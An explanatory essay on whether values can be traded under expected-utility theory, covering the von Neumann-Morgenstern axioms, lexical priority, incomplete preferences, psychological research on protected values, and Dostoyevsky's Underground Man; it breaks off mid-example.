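# Whether some values can be traded for expected-utility gains

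## What does expected-utility theory say about trading one value for another?

Expected-utility theory is the standard theory of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. It says that the preferences of a rational agent (a person, or anything else that can deliberate and act) fit a scheme in which every possible outcome has a number, its utility, and the agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls this the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which means rationality in choosing means to one's ends, whatever the ends are. Economists have often used the theory to describe how people do choose, while philosophers mostly use it to say how people should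 choose. Only the second use matters for the dispute here.

If a single number covers everything an agent cares about in an outcome, then leisure, honesty, loyalty and money all sit on one scale, and it seems the agent could give up some of any one of them for enough of another. There are two old objections to this. One is that people will act against every calculated advantage to show that their will is their own. The other is that an agent's present and future desires do not fit on one scale at all. Both are objections to the scale, so their strength depends largely on where the scale comes from.

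### The four axioms

The scale is a result and not a starting assumption. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived it in 1944 from four conditions, or axioms, on an agent's preferences. To prefer one option to another is to rank it higher, and the word implies nothing about selfish motives. The options include gambles, which give different outcomes with known probabilities. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives them, put into words, the axioms are:

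1. Completeness. Given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Example: an agent comparing two more people who learn to read with two more people who live to sixty either ranks one result higher or counts them equal.
2. Transitivity. If B is at least as good as A for the agent, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. Example: someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam.
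3. Continuity. If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Example: for the same traveller, some chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam as the losing prize, is exactly as good as Bangkok for certain.
4. Independence. If the agent prefers A to B, mixing both with the same chance of some third outcome leaves the preference as it was. Example: someone who would rather bet on heads for $10,000 than on tails for $100 should still bet on heads after learning that the organiser may call off the game.

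Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u*, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, such that the agent prefers one gamble to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. (They also assumed that an agent treats a gamble whose prizes are further gambles as one gamble with the same overall odds.) For a gamble that yields outcomes O₁, O₂ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the formula is

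EU = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + …

To measure the traveller's utility for Bangkok, we give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. We then offer a gamble between those two and raise the chance of Cardiff until the traveller is indifferent between the gamble and a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4, because 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. A traveller who would swap Bangkok for a gamble with only a slim chance of Cardiff evidently thinks Bangkok is hardly better than Amsterdam.

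In this procedure, only preferences over gambles determine how far apart the numbers should be. Completeness and transitivity are enough to rank a finite set of options, but a ranking doesn't show the distances between them. Suppose one even gamble has prizes labelled 2 and 4, and another has prizes labelled 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Relabelling the 5 as a 10 keeps the prizes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, which is now the higher of the two.

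The traveller's preferences still leave open the zero point and the size of the unit. The utilities could equally be 1 for Amsterdam, 4 for Bangkok and 5 for Cardiff. If *u* represents an agent's preferences, then so does *au* + *b*, for any positive *a* and any *b*, and nothing else does. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew compares this with temperature. In Celsius, 20 degrees is twice 10 degrees, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, so it makes no sense to call one day twice as hot as another. It does make sense to compare differences, so an agent can care twice as much about the step from A to B as about the step from C to D.

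### What utility is, and why anyone should obey the axioms

In expected-utility theory, a utility function represents a ranking, and the ranking can rest on anything. The word "utility" misleads people because it suggests pleasure, money, or one's own advantage. A parent who would give up a career for a sick child has a utility function that gives the child's health great weight, and she need not expect to enjoy the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the common belief that utility must be selfish to economic models, in which the agents usually are. Nor is utility an extra good that a rational agent pursues alongside the others. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an online introduction to the subject, notes that an agent could drop the abstract unit and measure everything in some pleasure it already values, such as ten seconds of watching a cat chase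 a laser pointer, without changing its choices.

So the theory requires only that an agent's preferences be consistent with one another, whatever the agent's ends are. The usual argument for this requirement is the money pump, which aims to show that an agent with inconsistent preferences will pay money and get nothing in return. Arbital's example is a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He starts with a slice of mushroom, pays a penny to swap it for pineapple, and then accepts free swaps to onion and back to mushroom. He ends up with the slice he began with and one penny less.

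This simple form of the argument fails, as the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains, because it works only on a diner who doesn't foresee the later offers. A diner who knows the whole sequence reasons backwards. At the last step he would swap onion for mushroom, so accepting onion at the second step means ending up with mushroom, which he likes less than pineapple. He will therefore refuse the onion. This means his penny at the first step buys him a slice of pineapple that he gets to keep, and he prefers that to mushroom, so by his own preferences he has lost nothing. But the textbook repairs the argument with a different sequence of offers, which leaves even an agent who foresees everything with what he started with, minus a penny he could have kept. It adds that similar sequences exist for almost all preferences that violate the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.

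It is less clear how far this applies. The economist Maurice Allais raised a famous problem for independence. Many people prefer £1,000 for certain to a gamble with an 80% chance of £1,000, a 19% chance of £1,200 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 19% chance of £1,200 to a 20% chance of £1,000. Each preference looks sensible, but no assignment of utilities to the sums of money fits both.

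Continuity is the axiom that matters most for trading values, and some supporters of expected-utility theory defend it least. It implies that someone who prefers $50 to $40 would accept some probability of dying today, perhaps a minute one, to get the $50. People already take such risks when they drive an extra mile to save $10, even if the implication sounds monstrous at first. *Why you must maximize expected utility*, which uses this example, does not treat continuity as a requirement of rationality, despite its title. It recommends the axiom because it simplifies the mathematics and makes almost no practical difference in everyday life. An agent might reject continuity or completeness on principle, and whether it could do so rationally is a separate question.

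### How a rate of exchange follows

Suppose that Nadia, whose preferences satisfy the axioms, is choosing between two jobs. The quiet job pays £40,000 a year and leaves her 30 free hours a week. The busy job leaves her 20, and she would be indifferent between the two if it paid £55,000. The ten extra free hours a week are therefore worth £15,000 a year to her, an average of £1,500 a year for each weekly hour. She should turn the busy job down if it pays £50,000 and take it if it pays £60,000.

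Time and money can be traded for each other and still be different kinds of things, and the rate need not stay constant. Someone with only five free hours left might want far more than £1,500 for one of them. But her choices have to be consistent. Arbital gives an example of inconsistent choices in which a trader, Alice, starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples and gained nothing. No fixed relative price of apples and oranges is consistent with all her trades.

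An agent can have a rate of exchange without ever thinking of one. Another of Arbital's cases is a hospital administrator with $100 million to spend, who cares only about saving as many lives as possible. A dialysis machine at $100,000 would save three lives, a liver transplant at $1 million would save one, and $10,000 of hygiene training for nurses would save a hundred. If he spends the budget well, there will be some cut-off, say $500,000 per life, and he will fund every option that costs less per life and reject every option that costs more (leaving aside options too big for the remaining budget). An observer could infer the price of a life from his decisions, even though the idea might appall him, because any other pattern of spending would have saved fewer people with the same money.

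Suppose the busy job's pay is now uncertain. Nadia would earn £40,000 if the firm has a poor year and £70,000 if it has a good one, with 20 free hours either way. Let the poor year have a utility of 0 and the good year a utility of 1. If she finds the quiet job exactly as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of the good year, the quiet job has a utility of 0.6. When good and poor years are equally likely, the busy job pays £55,000 on average, which is her price for the ten hours. But its expected utility is only 0.5, so she should decline it. For the busy job to match the quiet one, she needs a 60% chance of the good year, which brings the average pay to £58,000.

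The missing £3,000 shows again that utility is not the same as money. A guaranteed £55,000 with 20 free hours is as good to Nadia as the quiet job, so it also has a utility of 0.6. The first £15,000 above the poor year's pay therefore adds 0.6 to her utility, and the next £15,000 adds only 0.4. Economists call this declining marginal utility, and it is their standard way of representing risk aversion.

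An agent who obeys the axioms can refuse to give something up outright, however much money is offered, but it cannot refuse every gamble in which that thing is at stake. If the utility of extra pay levels off as pay rises, there may be no salary at which Nadia would give up all her free time for life. But if she prefers £41,000 with her evenings free to £40,000 with her evenings free, continuity implies that she would accept some small risk of losing her evenings for good to get the extra £1,000.

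### Three senses of trading a value

Throughout, Nadia exchanges only goods, and her preferences stay the same. People who talk about trading one value for another often mean something else. Arguments about the theory go wrong when they switch between meanings, so it helps to name each of the three.

Nadia makes an *exchange* when she takes the busy job at £60,000. She accepts less of one good, free time, for more of another, money. Her preferences stay fixed, so free time matters to her as much as it did before.

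A *sacrifice*, by contrast, sets aside a present desire for a future one. Suppose Nadia expects to care much more about savings at fifty than she does today. She currently ranks the quiet job higher, but she takes the busy one for the sake of her future self.

A *surrender* goes further, because she gives up the value itself. Suppose she knows that a few years at the busy firm would make her stop wanting free evenings, and she accepts this in return for the pay. Afterwards she has the money and does not miss the evenings.

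Expected-utility theory applies directly to exchange, because the theorem derives one utility function from one set of preferences, and that function can be used to evaluate an exchange. Sacrifice involves two functions, one for Nadia's current values and one for her future values. Each has its own arbitrary zero and unit, and the theorem provides no way to combine them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the same obstacle for two people who rank three holidays alike and accept the same gambles among them. One may be delighted by Cardiff while the other considers it only the least bad option, and their utility functions could not reveal the difference. The problem also arises when the two functions belong to one person at thirty and at fifty.

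Pettigrew builds his book on cases of this kind. His character Aneri can train as a police officer or work as a conservation officer for her local council. She now values conformity a little more than self-direction, and conservation would suit her well, while police work would frustrate her. But police training would probably teach her to value conformity more, after which police work would suit her slightly better than conservation would suit her now. Which of her utility functions should she use to decide?

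One reply is that there is no puzzle because Aneri should just use her present utilities, which already cover everything she cares about, including how much she cares about what she will want later. Pettigrew concedes that this would be right if utilities only summarized preferences. But he holds that people's values explain their preferences, and on that view Aneri still has to work out how much her later values should count in her decision. Even if the reply is correct, it does not help her much, because the axioms allow her present utilities to give her later self great weight or none.

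To handle surrender, the theory needs a different kind of addition. It can treat "becoming someone who does not want free evenings" as one more outcome and give it a utility, but someone has to decide whether that utility comes from Nadia's present ranking or her later one. By her present ranking she has lost something she wanted and been compensated for it, while by her later ranking she has lost nothing. She must also predict what she will choose after the change, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast before he heard the sirens. The axioms govern preferences at a single time, so they contain no rule for dealing with a later self who will disagree.

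## Can a rational agent refuse to put a price on a value?

Many people say they would not sell a friend, or let a species die out, for any amount of money. Expected-utility theory partly allows this. An agent who obeys the four axioms can refuse every sum offered for a certain loss, provided the value it places on money has an upper limit, but it can't refuse every gamble that risks the loss in exchange for money.

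Someone who wants to refuse more firmly can give the value absolute priority over money or decline to rank the two. Either choice violates an axiom of expected utility theory, so we need to know what the agent loses by violating it and whether giving the value a very large but finite weight would work just as well.

### Absolute priority

An agent gives one value *lexical priority* over another when no amount of the second makes up for any loss of the first. The term comes from dictionaries, where "azure" comes before "bad" because of its first letter, and later letters matter only when the earlier ones are the same. Omar, who approves road schemes, would be giving safety lexical priority over money if he ranked his options by the chance that somebody dies and considered money only when those chances were exactly equal.

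Take three outcomes. In A, nobody dies and Omar's department saves £10. In B, nobody dies and it saves nothing. In C, somebody dies and it saves nothing. Omar prefers A to B and B to C, so continuity requires some gamble between A and C that he finds exactly as good as B. There is no such gamble:

1. If the chance of C is zero, the gamble is simply A, and he prefers it to B.
2. If the chance of C is 1 in 100, the gamble carries a higher chance of death than B does, so he prefers B.
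3. If the chance of C is 1 in a trillion, the gamble still carries a higher chance of death than B, so he still prefers B. The same goes for any chance above zero.

Omar's preference reverses as soon as the chance rises above zero, and he is never indifferent. Above zero, raising the saving in A from £10 to £10 billion makes no difference, because he does not compare the money.

Continuity is the only axiom Omar breaks. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that a list of utilities can represent preferences like his. The agent compares expected utilities on the first item of the list and moves to the next item only if there is a tie. Huang (1998), in *Dangers of Monetary Commensurability*, likewise describes an agent who can order every option, although no continuous function that gives each option a single number will reproduce the order. Omar's preferences may be flawed in some other way, but they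 form one consistent ranking, so nobody can lead him round in a circle of trades like the diner with the pizza.

The trouble is that, under this ranking, he could not approve of crossing a street to pick up a dropped $10 bill if staying put were even slightly safer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example of an everyday risk. If one road scheme costs £1 million, and another costs £900 million and lowers the chance of a death by 1 in a trillion, he has to choose the second. Almost any two real options differ at least slightly in the chance that somebody dies, so money and everything else he ranks below preventing deaths will almost never affect his decisions.

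Infinite values also make it hard to combine the preferences of a group. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, note that if a survey asks people what they would pay to save a forest, and one respondent gives the forest infinite value, the average is infinite whatever the others answer. If another respondent gives infinite value to human health, the survey can't guide any decision that affects both the forest and human health.

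Omar might respond by ignoring very small chances of death, say those below 1 in a million. But a million separate decisions, each just under his limit, carry about a 63% chance of at least one death. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised this kind of objection in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). They argued that two acts can each fall under the limit while the pair exceeds it, so the agent may do either one but not both. Baron and Leshner apply similar reasoning to policy. If officials repeatedly make a type of decision that has a 10% chance of wiping out a species, about a tenth of those decisions will wipe one out.

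A better option is to give priority to a rule about acts. "Never kill anyone deliberately" is much easier to follow than "minimise the chance of death", because there is nearly always something Omar can do that he knows is not a deliberate killing. He can then weigh drawbacks and risks as usual among the acts that the rule permits. But he will have to keep to the rule even when breaking it once would stop five other people from breaking it. He will also meet cases where he can't tell whether an act falls under the rule, just as a surgeon may be almost sure, but not certain, that an unconscious patient agreed to an operation. The surgeon has to decide how much certainty is enough, which raises the question about small chances again.

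### A very large but finite weight

Expected-utility theory lets Omar give a death any finite weight. Suppose he counts a death as a loss of 1,000 units, and no amount of money could ever be worth more than 100 units to him. He will then refuse any sum in exchange for a certain death, because he would gain at most 100 units and lose 1,000. He can truthfully say that he would not let somebody die for any sum, and he still obeys all four axioms.

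He does have a price for risk. If saving £10 is worth 0.00001 units and a death counts for 1,000, he should accept up to a 1 in 100 million chance of a death to save £10. For the largest fortune he can imagine, he should accept any chance up to just under 1 in 10. If a risk that high horrifies him, he can give a death more weight. At a billion units per death, the largest fortune would justify a risk of at most 1 in 10 million.

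Without the ceiling on the value of money, a large enough sum would outweigh even a certain death. Baron and Leshner argue that people who trade at low probabilities should also trade at high ones, but they too make an exception for cases where the utility of the benefit has a maximum.

But if Omar raised the weight far enough, he would spend hundreds of millions to avoid a 1 in a trillion chance of a death, just as he did under absolute priority, and this time he would break no axiom. The absurd behaviour comes from caring so much about one thing that tiny differences in its probability outweigh everything else, and an agent can do that even if it accepts continuity. Accepting continuity does let an agent choose a smaller weight, but to choose one it has to decide which risks are worth taking.

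### When two options have no ranking

Some people would answer that there is no correct weight to find. Suppose Tomas can train as a cellist or as a nurse. He has tried both and thought about it for months, and he doesn't prefer either. This could mean that he is indifferent, in which case the two careers are exactly equal for him, or it could mean that he has no ranking of them. Philosophers use the *small-improvement argument* to tell these apart:

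1. Tomas does not prefer the cello to nursing, or nursing to the cello.
2. He prefers the cello with an extra £500 a year to the cello without it.
3. If he were indifferent between the cello and nursing, it would follow that he prefers the cello with the extra £500 to nursing.
4. But he doesn't. The £500 leaves him as torn as he was before.

So he is not indifferent. He does not rank the two careers, which means his preferences are incomplete. The philosopher Joseph Raz treated this pattern as the sign of what he called incommensurability, the absence of any common measure between two options.

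Even if Tomas has a ranking and doesn't know what it is, that alone doesn't explain why £500 fails to settle his choice. If he were only unsure which career is better, and went by expected value, £500 should decide the matter whenever the careers came out level. We would also have to assume that he can't work out the expected values. The philosopher John Broome offers a different account, on which the comparison is vague, so that asking whether the cello is better is like asking whether a man with some hair left is bald.

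Whether the gap makes Tomas irrational depends on what a preference is. If a preference is only a disposition to choose, he has no gap, because he will end up doing something. Most philosophers think of a preference as a judgement that explains the choice, and many of them hold, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that rationality applies to the judgements people have but doesn't require them to have one about everything. Most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in asking only that an agent could fill the gaps without breaking the other requirements. Tomas could do so by ranking nursing above both versions of the cello career, below both, or between them.

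Gaps in preferences may be common when people judge by several criteria. Nurmi, in *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences*, imagines a voter who compares two candidates on three issues, using five criteria such as experience and negotiating skill. Candidate X does better on two of the three issues by each of three criteria, and candidate Y does better on every issue by the other two. X wins by three to two if the voter first decides which candidate is better by each criterion, but Y wins on all three issues if she first decides which is better on each issue. Nurmi concludes that she may reasonably have no preference. The example isn't decisive, because a voter who counted all fifteen verdicts separately would find Y ahead by nine to six. But she would need a reason to count that way, and she can't get one from the criteria.

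In *Hard Choices* (1986), the philosopher Isaac Levi proposes a rule for someone with a gap who has to act. Under this rule, Tomas should consider every way of weighing his values that he has not ruled out. An option is *admissible* if it is best on at least one of these weighings, and he may choose any admissible option. Suppose he cares about art and about helping people, and has ruled out no way of weighing the two. The cello scores 10 for art and 0 for helping, nursing scores 0 and 10, and a job as a music therapist scores 4 and 4. However he divides the weight, either the cello or nursing scores at least 5 while therapy scores 4, so therapy is inadmissible, even though neither of the other careers beats it on every weighing. If therapy scored 6 and 6, it would be best whenever the weights were roughly even, and Tomas could choose it. Levi adds that choosing an admissible option doesn't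 settle the conflict, so Tomas can become a nurse without having decided that nursing is better.

Tomas is still vulnerable to a money pump. Suppose he has the cello place with the extra £500. Somebody offers to swap it for a nursing place, and he accepts, since he doesn't prefer what he has. He is then offered a cello place without the £500 in exchange for the nursing place, and he accepts that too. He now has something he likes less than what he started with. Foresight doesn't protect him as it protected the diner in the simple pizza case, because even if he sees both offers coming, he has no preference that would make him turn down the second.

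In *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley suggests a rule that would protect Tomas, which is never to choose an option he likes less than one he has already turned down. Tomas turned down the better cello place, so he refuses the worse one and stays a nurse. His preferences allowed the bad swap but didn't require it, so following the rule violates none of them.

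Johan Gustafsson, who defends the axioms in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), objects to this sort of rule because it makes a choice depend on options that are no longer available. Someone with exactly Tomas's preferences who had started with the nursing place could accept the plain cello place that Tomas must refuse. This dependence on the past seems a minor drawback, given that Tomas never ends up worse off by his own ranking. If a rational agent may take account of its past in this way, the money pump doesn't show that incomplete preferences are irrational.

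Incompleteness, however, is a poor basis for refusing a price. An extra £500 doesn't persuade Tomas to take up the cello, but an extra £50,000 might, in which case he has a price, though it is a range rather than an exact sum. If instead no sum of money ranks above or below a friendship, selling the friendship is just as admissible as keeping it, so a person who would never sell a friend needs some further reason to refuse.

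### Friends and money

Raz gives a reason for refusing to price some values in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). If somebody offered you a large sum to leave your spouse for a month, you would probably be insulted. Raz thinks this is because the exchange would express the view that your spouse's company has a cash equivalent. On his view, believing that it has none is part of what makes a person capable of being a spouse or a friend. This is the claim of *constitutive incommensurability*. Raz does not infer that companionship is worth more than money. If it were, anyone who spent a month away from home for a well-paid job would be acting against reason, and he thinks they need not be.

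Medin, Schwartz and colleagues (1999), in *The semantic side of decision making*, found something close to what Raz describes. They asked 18 students to imagine being married and say how much money they would want, along with an identical ring, in exchange for their wedding ring. Sixteen said that no amount would be enough, and the other two named $100,000 and $1 million. Refusals were less common when another 18 students considered an ordinary gold ring. One student wrote that to trade the wedding ring "would be a betrayal". But when the researchers asked in what circumstances they might trade it, the students often mentioned paying for a child's education or a necessary operation. They seem to have objected much more to making money from the ring than to giving it up for the family. The sample is tiny and the marriages were imaginary, so the study illustrates Raz's claim but is weak evidence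 for it.

The legal scholar Matthew Adler was not persuaded by constitutive incommensurability. Huang reports that he regarded it as an unproven psychological claim that people can't be properly moved by friendship or parenthood unless they believe these have no monetary equivalent. He added that if no finite sum makes up for the loss of a child, this is a fact about how parents rank outcomes that cost-benefit analysis can record accurately. The philosopher Ruth Chang argued in a 2001 article that a good friend can compare friendship with cash and conclude that friendship is far better. If she is right, the insulted spouse has made a comparison, and the offer is insulting because the answer is so obvious.

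Another reply is that people trade these goods indirectly all the time. A father would be outraged if someone offered to buy his time with his daughter, yet he takes a job that pays £6,000 a year more and adds an hour to his commute 200 days a year. He has sold 200 hours with her at £30 each. When he drives her to a cheaper supermarket, he accepts a tiny risk to her life to save a few pounds.

People who refuse to think about such exchanges still make them, and may pay more as a result. *The price of not putting a price on love* (2016) reports three studies of people making purchases connected with loved ones. Because they avoided weighing money against love, they didn't look for cheaper options or ask for lower prices, and they spent more than they would have otherwise.

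Raz can accept all this. The father gives up hours with his daughter without giving up being her father. He doesn't have to believe that £30 would make up for a lost hour, even if an observer can calculate that figure from his choices. Raz's claim is about which exchanges a parent or friend will consider and what it would mean to accept one, while expected-utility theory is about whether the choices are consistent with each other.

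The trades people do make should still be consistent with each other. Suppose the father turns down £300 to work an extra hour one evening, then accepts £30 for an extra hour on another evening, when nothing relevant has changed. Had he done the reverse, he would have had just as much time with his daughter and £270 more to spend on her. He can notice this without being disloyal to her. So the argument from friendship gives people a good reason to reject some offers outright, but no reason to be inconsistent about the time and risk they do trade.

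### What people do when someone asks them to trade

Psychologists have studied such refusals for decades. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) proposed that a *protected value*, which a person says must not be traded for any benefit, expresses an absolute rule about actions rather than their consequences. In *Taboo Trade-offs*, Fiske and Tetlock observed that people find it offensive to be asked what their children or their loyalty to their country would be worth in money. Lim and Baron found protected values in Malaysia and Singapore as well as the United States, and didn't think that posturing or mere strength of feeling explained them.

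People in surveys often refuse to trade a value for any benefit. Baron and Leshner interviewed 50 students about 13 actions, such as cutting down an old-growth forest, and asked whether each could be acceptable if the benefits were great enough. In 57% of cases the students said it never could. The figure ranged from 28% for eating tuna when the fishing kills dolphins to 90% for a company dumping its trash in a river. Poliquin (2010), in *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making*, got similar results from 76 adults and five actions. The adults could imagine no acceptable instance in 49% of cases, ranging from 17% for using embryonic stem cells to grow human organs in chimpanzees to 72% for dumping factory waste in a river.

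People drop some of these refusals when they think about them further. In Baron and Leshner's first experiment, interviewers asked students to imagine benefits that would justify the actions the students had ruled out. They could do this for about half of their protected values, but changed their answers for only about 10%. In a later experiment with 63 people online, the share of protected values fell from 48% to 34% for the actions that people had to reconsider, and stayed about the same for the rest.

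Poliquin instead asked people about concrete trades, such as whether it was acceptable to eliminate 100 factory jobs to save four species. People abandoned 17% of their protected values when they only had to answer yes, no or indifferent, but only 3% when they had to name an acceptable amount themselves and the instructions included a reminder that they could answer "never".

Lowering the probability of harm has a much larger effect. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people to act as officials deciding whether to approve a new genetically engineered wheat. The possible harms included deaths from allergic reactions and the extinction of wild species, and the possible benefits included halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries. When asked about a particular harm, some respondents said the wheat was acceptable only if there was no harm at all, or was unacceptable even then. Baron and Leshner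 counted these answers as protected values. The table shows how often people approved the wheat when the benefit was certain.

| Chance of harm | Approval without a protected value | Approval with a protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

Baron and Leshner describe protected values as "strong opinions, weakly held". People who had just said that no harm was acceptable still approved the wheat 43% of the time when the chance of harm was small enough. In another experiment, respondents considered ten kinds of harm, including the loss of an unrecorded Native American language. When they had called a harm unacceptable at any probability, they still accepted a 1 in 10 million chance of a single instance more than half the time.

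People's reactions to a trade also depend on how it is described. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) reports five experiments on reactions to forbidden ways of thinking. People who met a *taboo trade-off*, which puts a money price on something sacred, responded with moral outrage and with "moral cleansing", an attempt to reaffirm their own values. Yet people often go along with the same trade when it is presented as routine or tragic, according to *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003). For instance, a hospital that refuses a child an operation looks monstrous if its reason is to save money, but only unlucky if another child needs the surgeon. The money saved might also have paid for another child's operation, so the two cases can differ mostly in how they are described.

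Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values*, found that the framing of a problem affected the choices of people with few protected values but not those of people with strong ones. Researchers disagree about whether people with protected values ignore how much harm is at stake. Bartels and Medin (2007), in *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?*, found them less sensitive to quantity than other people under one method of questioning and more sensitive under another.

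The answers fit several of the positions above, so they don't show that hardly anyone has a value without a price, though some people who claim to have one are surely confused. Someone who approves the wheat at a risk of 1 in 10 million and refuses it at 1 in 10 may give the harm a large but finite weight, which is consistent with the axioms. She may round tiny chances down to zero, as Baron and Leshner suggest. Or her rule may forbid deliberate destruction, in which case a remote risk doesn't break it. Her mistake may have been to tick a box that said "no harm" when she meant something less sweeping.

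The counterexamples are also weaker evidence than they look. Most of the ones people wrote in the online experiment involved trading like for like, such as one species for several others. An agent who gives species absolute priority over money would still accept that trade. In the first experiment, the interviewers told students that some of their answers were possibly "not really protected values" before inviting them to reconsider, so some students may have changed their answers out of politeness.

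Absolute priority could still be rational even if every respondent had accepted a trade. Many people make the choices that Allais described, and philosophers don't settle whether reason requires independence by counting them. The case against Omar rests on his willingness to spend £900 million to avoid a 1 in a trillion chance of a death, and it would be just as strong if everyone in the survey agreed with him.

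## Does the wish to assert oneself refute the theory?

The people in these surveys refused to trade particular things, such as a river or a language. A person can also turn down a good offer, whatever it contains, because she wants the decision to be hers. She may refuse the better of two jobs because her parents picked it, or keep smoking because everyone tells her to stop. If people care more about choosing for themselves than about anything they could choose, a theory on which they should take the option with the highest expected utility seems to leave out what matters most to them.

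The classic statement of this objection is in Fyodor Dostoyevsky's novel *Notes from the Underground* (1864). The narrator, whom critics call the Underground Man, is a retired civil servant who spends the first part of the book arguing with imaginary opponents.

### The Underground Man's argument

His opponents had a real counterpart in the radical writer Nikolai Chernyshevsky. The heroes of Chernyshevsky's 1863 novel *What Is to Be Done?* are *rational egoists*, who act only on informed calculations of their own interest and benefit everyone else by doing so. Rational egoism is the doctrine that people always pursue what they take to be their own advantage, and that the true advantages of different people don't conflict. On this view, wrongdoing is a kind of mistake that education can cure. In his 1860 essay *The Anthropological Principle in Philosophy*, Chernyshevsky had argued that the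 natural sciences leave no room for dualism in human nature. *The anthropological ethics of Chernyshevsky* reads him as hoping to turn inborn egoism into altruism through a society that respects everyone's interests.

The Underground Man's reply, most of it in chapter 7, goes roughly like this:

1. Rational egoists believe that people who fully understood their own advantage would always act on it.
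2. They take advantage to consist of goods such as prosperity, wealth, freedom and peace.
3. But some people understand perfectly well where these goods lie and deliberately act against them.
4. They do so in order to make a choice of their own, which is dearer to them than all the goods on the list. The narrator calls this the "most advantageous advantage".
5. Nobody can add it to the list, because people exercise it by going against whatever the list recommends.
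6. So no list of advantages can settle how people will act, or how they should.

The rational egoists forgot caprice, which is choosing something stupid because one feels like it. They can't have forgotten political liberty, since freedom is already on the list at step 2.

As evidence for step 3, the narrator describes a friend who eloquently explains what reason requires and then, within fifteen minutes and without provocation, does the opposite. Dostoyevsky himself had better evidence from his four years in a Siberian prison camp. Sarah Young, in *Russian thought lecture 5*, traces his view of freedom to the convicts he met there, who would do anything to feel that they still had a will, including things that got them punished.

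In chapter 8 the narrator considers what would happen if science found a formula for all our desires. We would then be like piano keys, which sound only when something strikes them, and he predicts that people would rebel. He says that a man with so much prosperity that he had nothing to do but sleep, eat cakes and have children would risk the cakes to prove that he isn't a piano key. If somebody had calculated even this rebellion in advance, the man would go mad on purpose. In chapter 9 the narrator asks how his opponents can be so sure that it is always bad for people to act against their normal interests. He suggests that people may be as fond of suffering as of well-being.

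### How far anyone endorses it

It is hard to say how much of this Dostoyevsky believed. In a note at the start of the book, he calls the narrator imaginary but adds that such people are bound to exist in Russian society. In chapter 11 the narrator swears that he doesn't believe a word he has written, then says that perhaps he does.

Scanlan, in *The Case against Rational Egoism in Dostoevsky's Notes from Underground* (1999), describes a long dispute among critics. Robert Jackson, in a 1958 study, portrayed the narrator at one point as conceding that reason is on his opponents' side, so he can only reject reason itself. Joseph Frank, Dostoyevsky's biographer, read the book as satire. On his reading, the narrator's intellect accepts Chernyshevsky's premises, including the denial of free will, but his conscience can't bear what follows from them. Dostoyevsky himself has no such conflict and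 opposes rational egoism throughout. Scanlan observes that anyone who rejects what follows from a set of premises has a logical reason to reject at least one of them. He thinks the narrator is making a reasoned case, however wildly he puts it.

Martinsen (2013), in *Ingratitude and the Underground*, agrees with Scanlan that Dostoyevsky refutes the doctrine partly by showing a real egoist, who is spiteful and miserable, in contrast to Chernyshevsky's charming ones. But she also thinks Dostoyevsky turns the narrator's rhetoric against him. In the second part of the book, Liza, a young prostitute, offers the Underground Man love, and he responds by giving her money. Martinsen attributes this to an ethics of autonomy so extreme that he can't accept kindness. Young likewise warns against taking the first part as a complete philosophy. She mentions a short passage, missing from the published text,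 that pointed to Christianity as a better ideal than the rationalists' utopia or the underground.

So it would be a mistake to cite Dostoyevsky as an authority for the claim that people ought to defy reason, though the argument may be sound regardless of who believes it.

### A price for defiance

In expected-utility theory, an agent can care about getting her own way, among other things. The theory doesn't claim that people who understand their own welfare will always pursue it. Steps 1 to 4 are a good argument against that claim, and most readers can think of somebody who has knowingly made himself worse off out of pride.

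The narrator expects this reply and has his opponents say that his special advantage is "advantage all the same". He answers that he is not playing with words, because this advantage upsets every system of classification.

Leila has to choose between a flat on a hill and a flat by a canal. Her brother, who is good at this sort of choice, compares the rent, the light and the journey to work, and tells her to take the hill flat. On everything he has considered, the hill flat is worth 10 to her and the canal flat is worth 7. But he has a habit of running her life, and she would get some satisfaction from ignoring him. If the value of acting on her own will is *s*, the hill flat is still worth 10, but the canal flat is now worth 7 + *s*. She should defy him if *s* is greater than 3.

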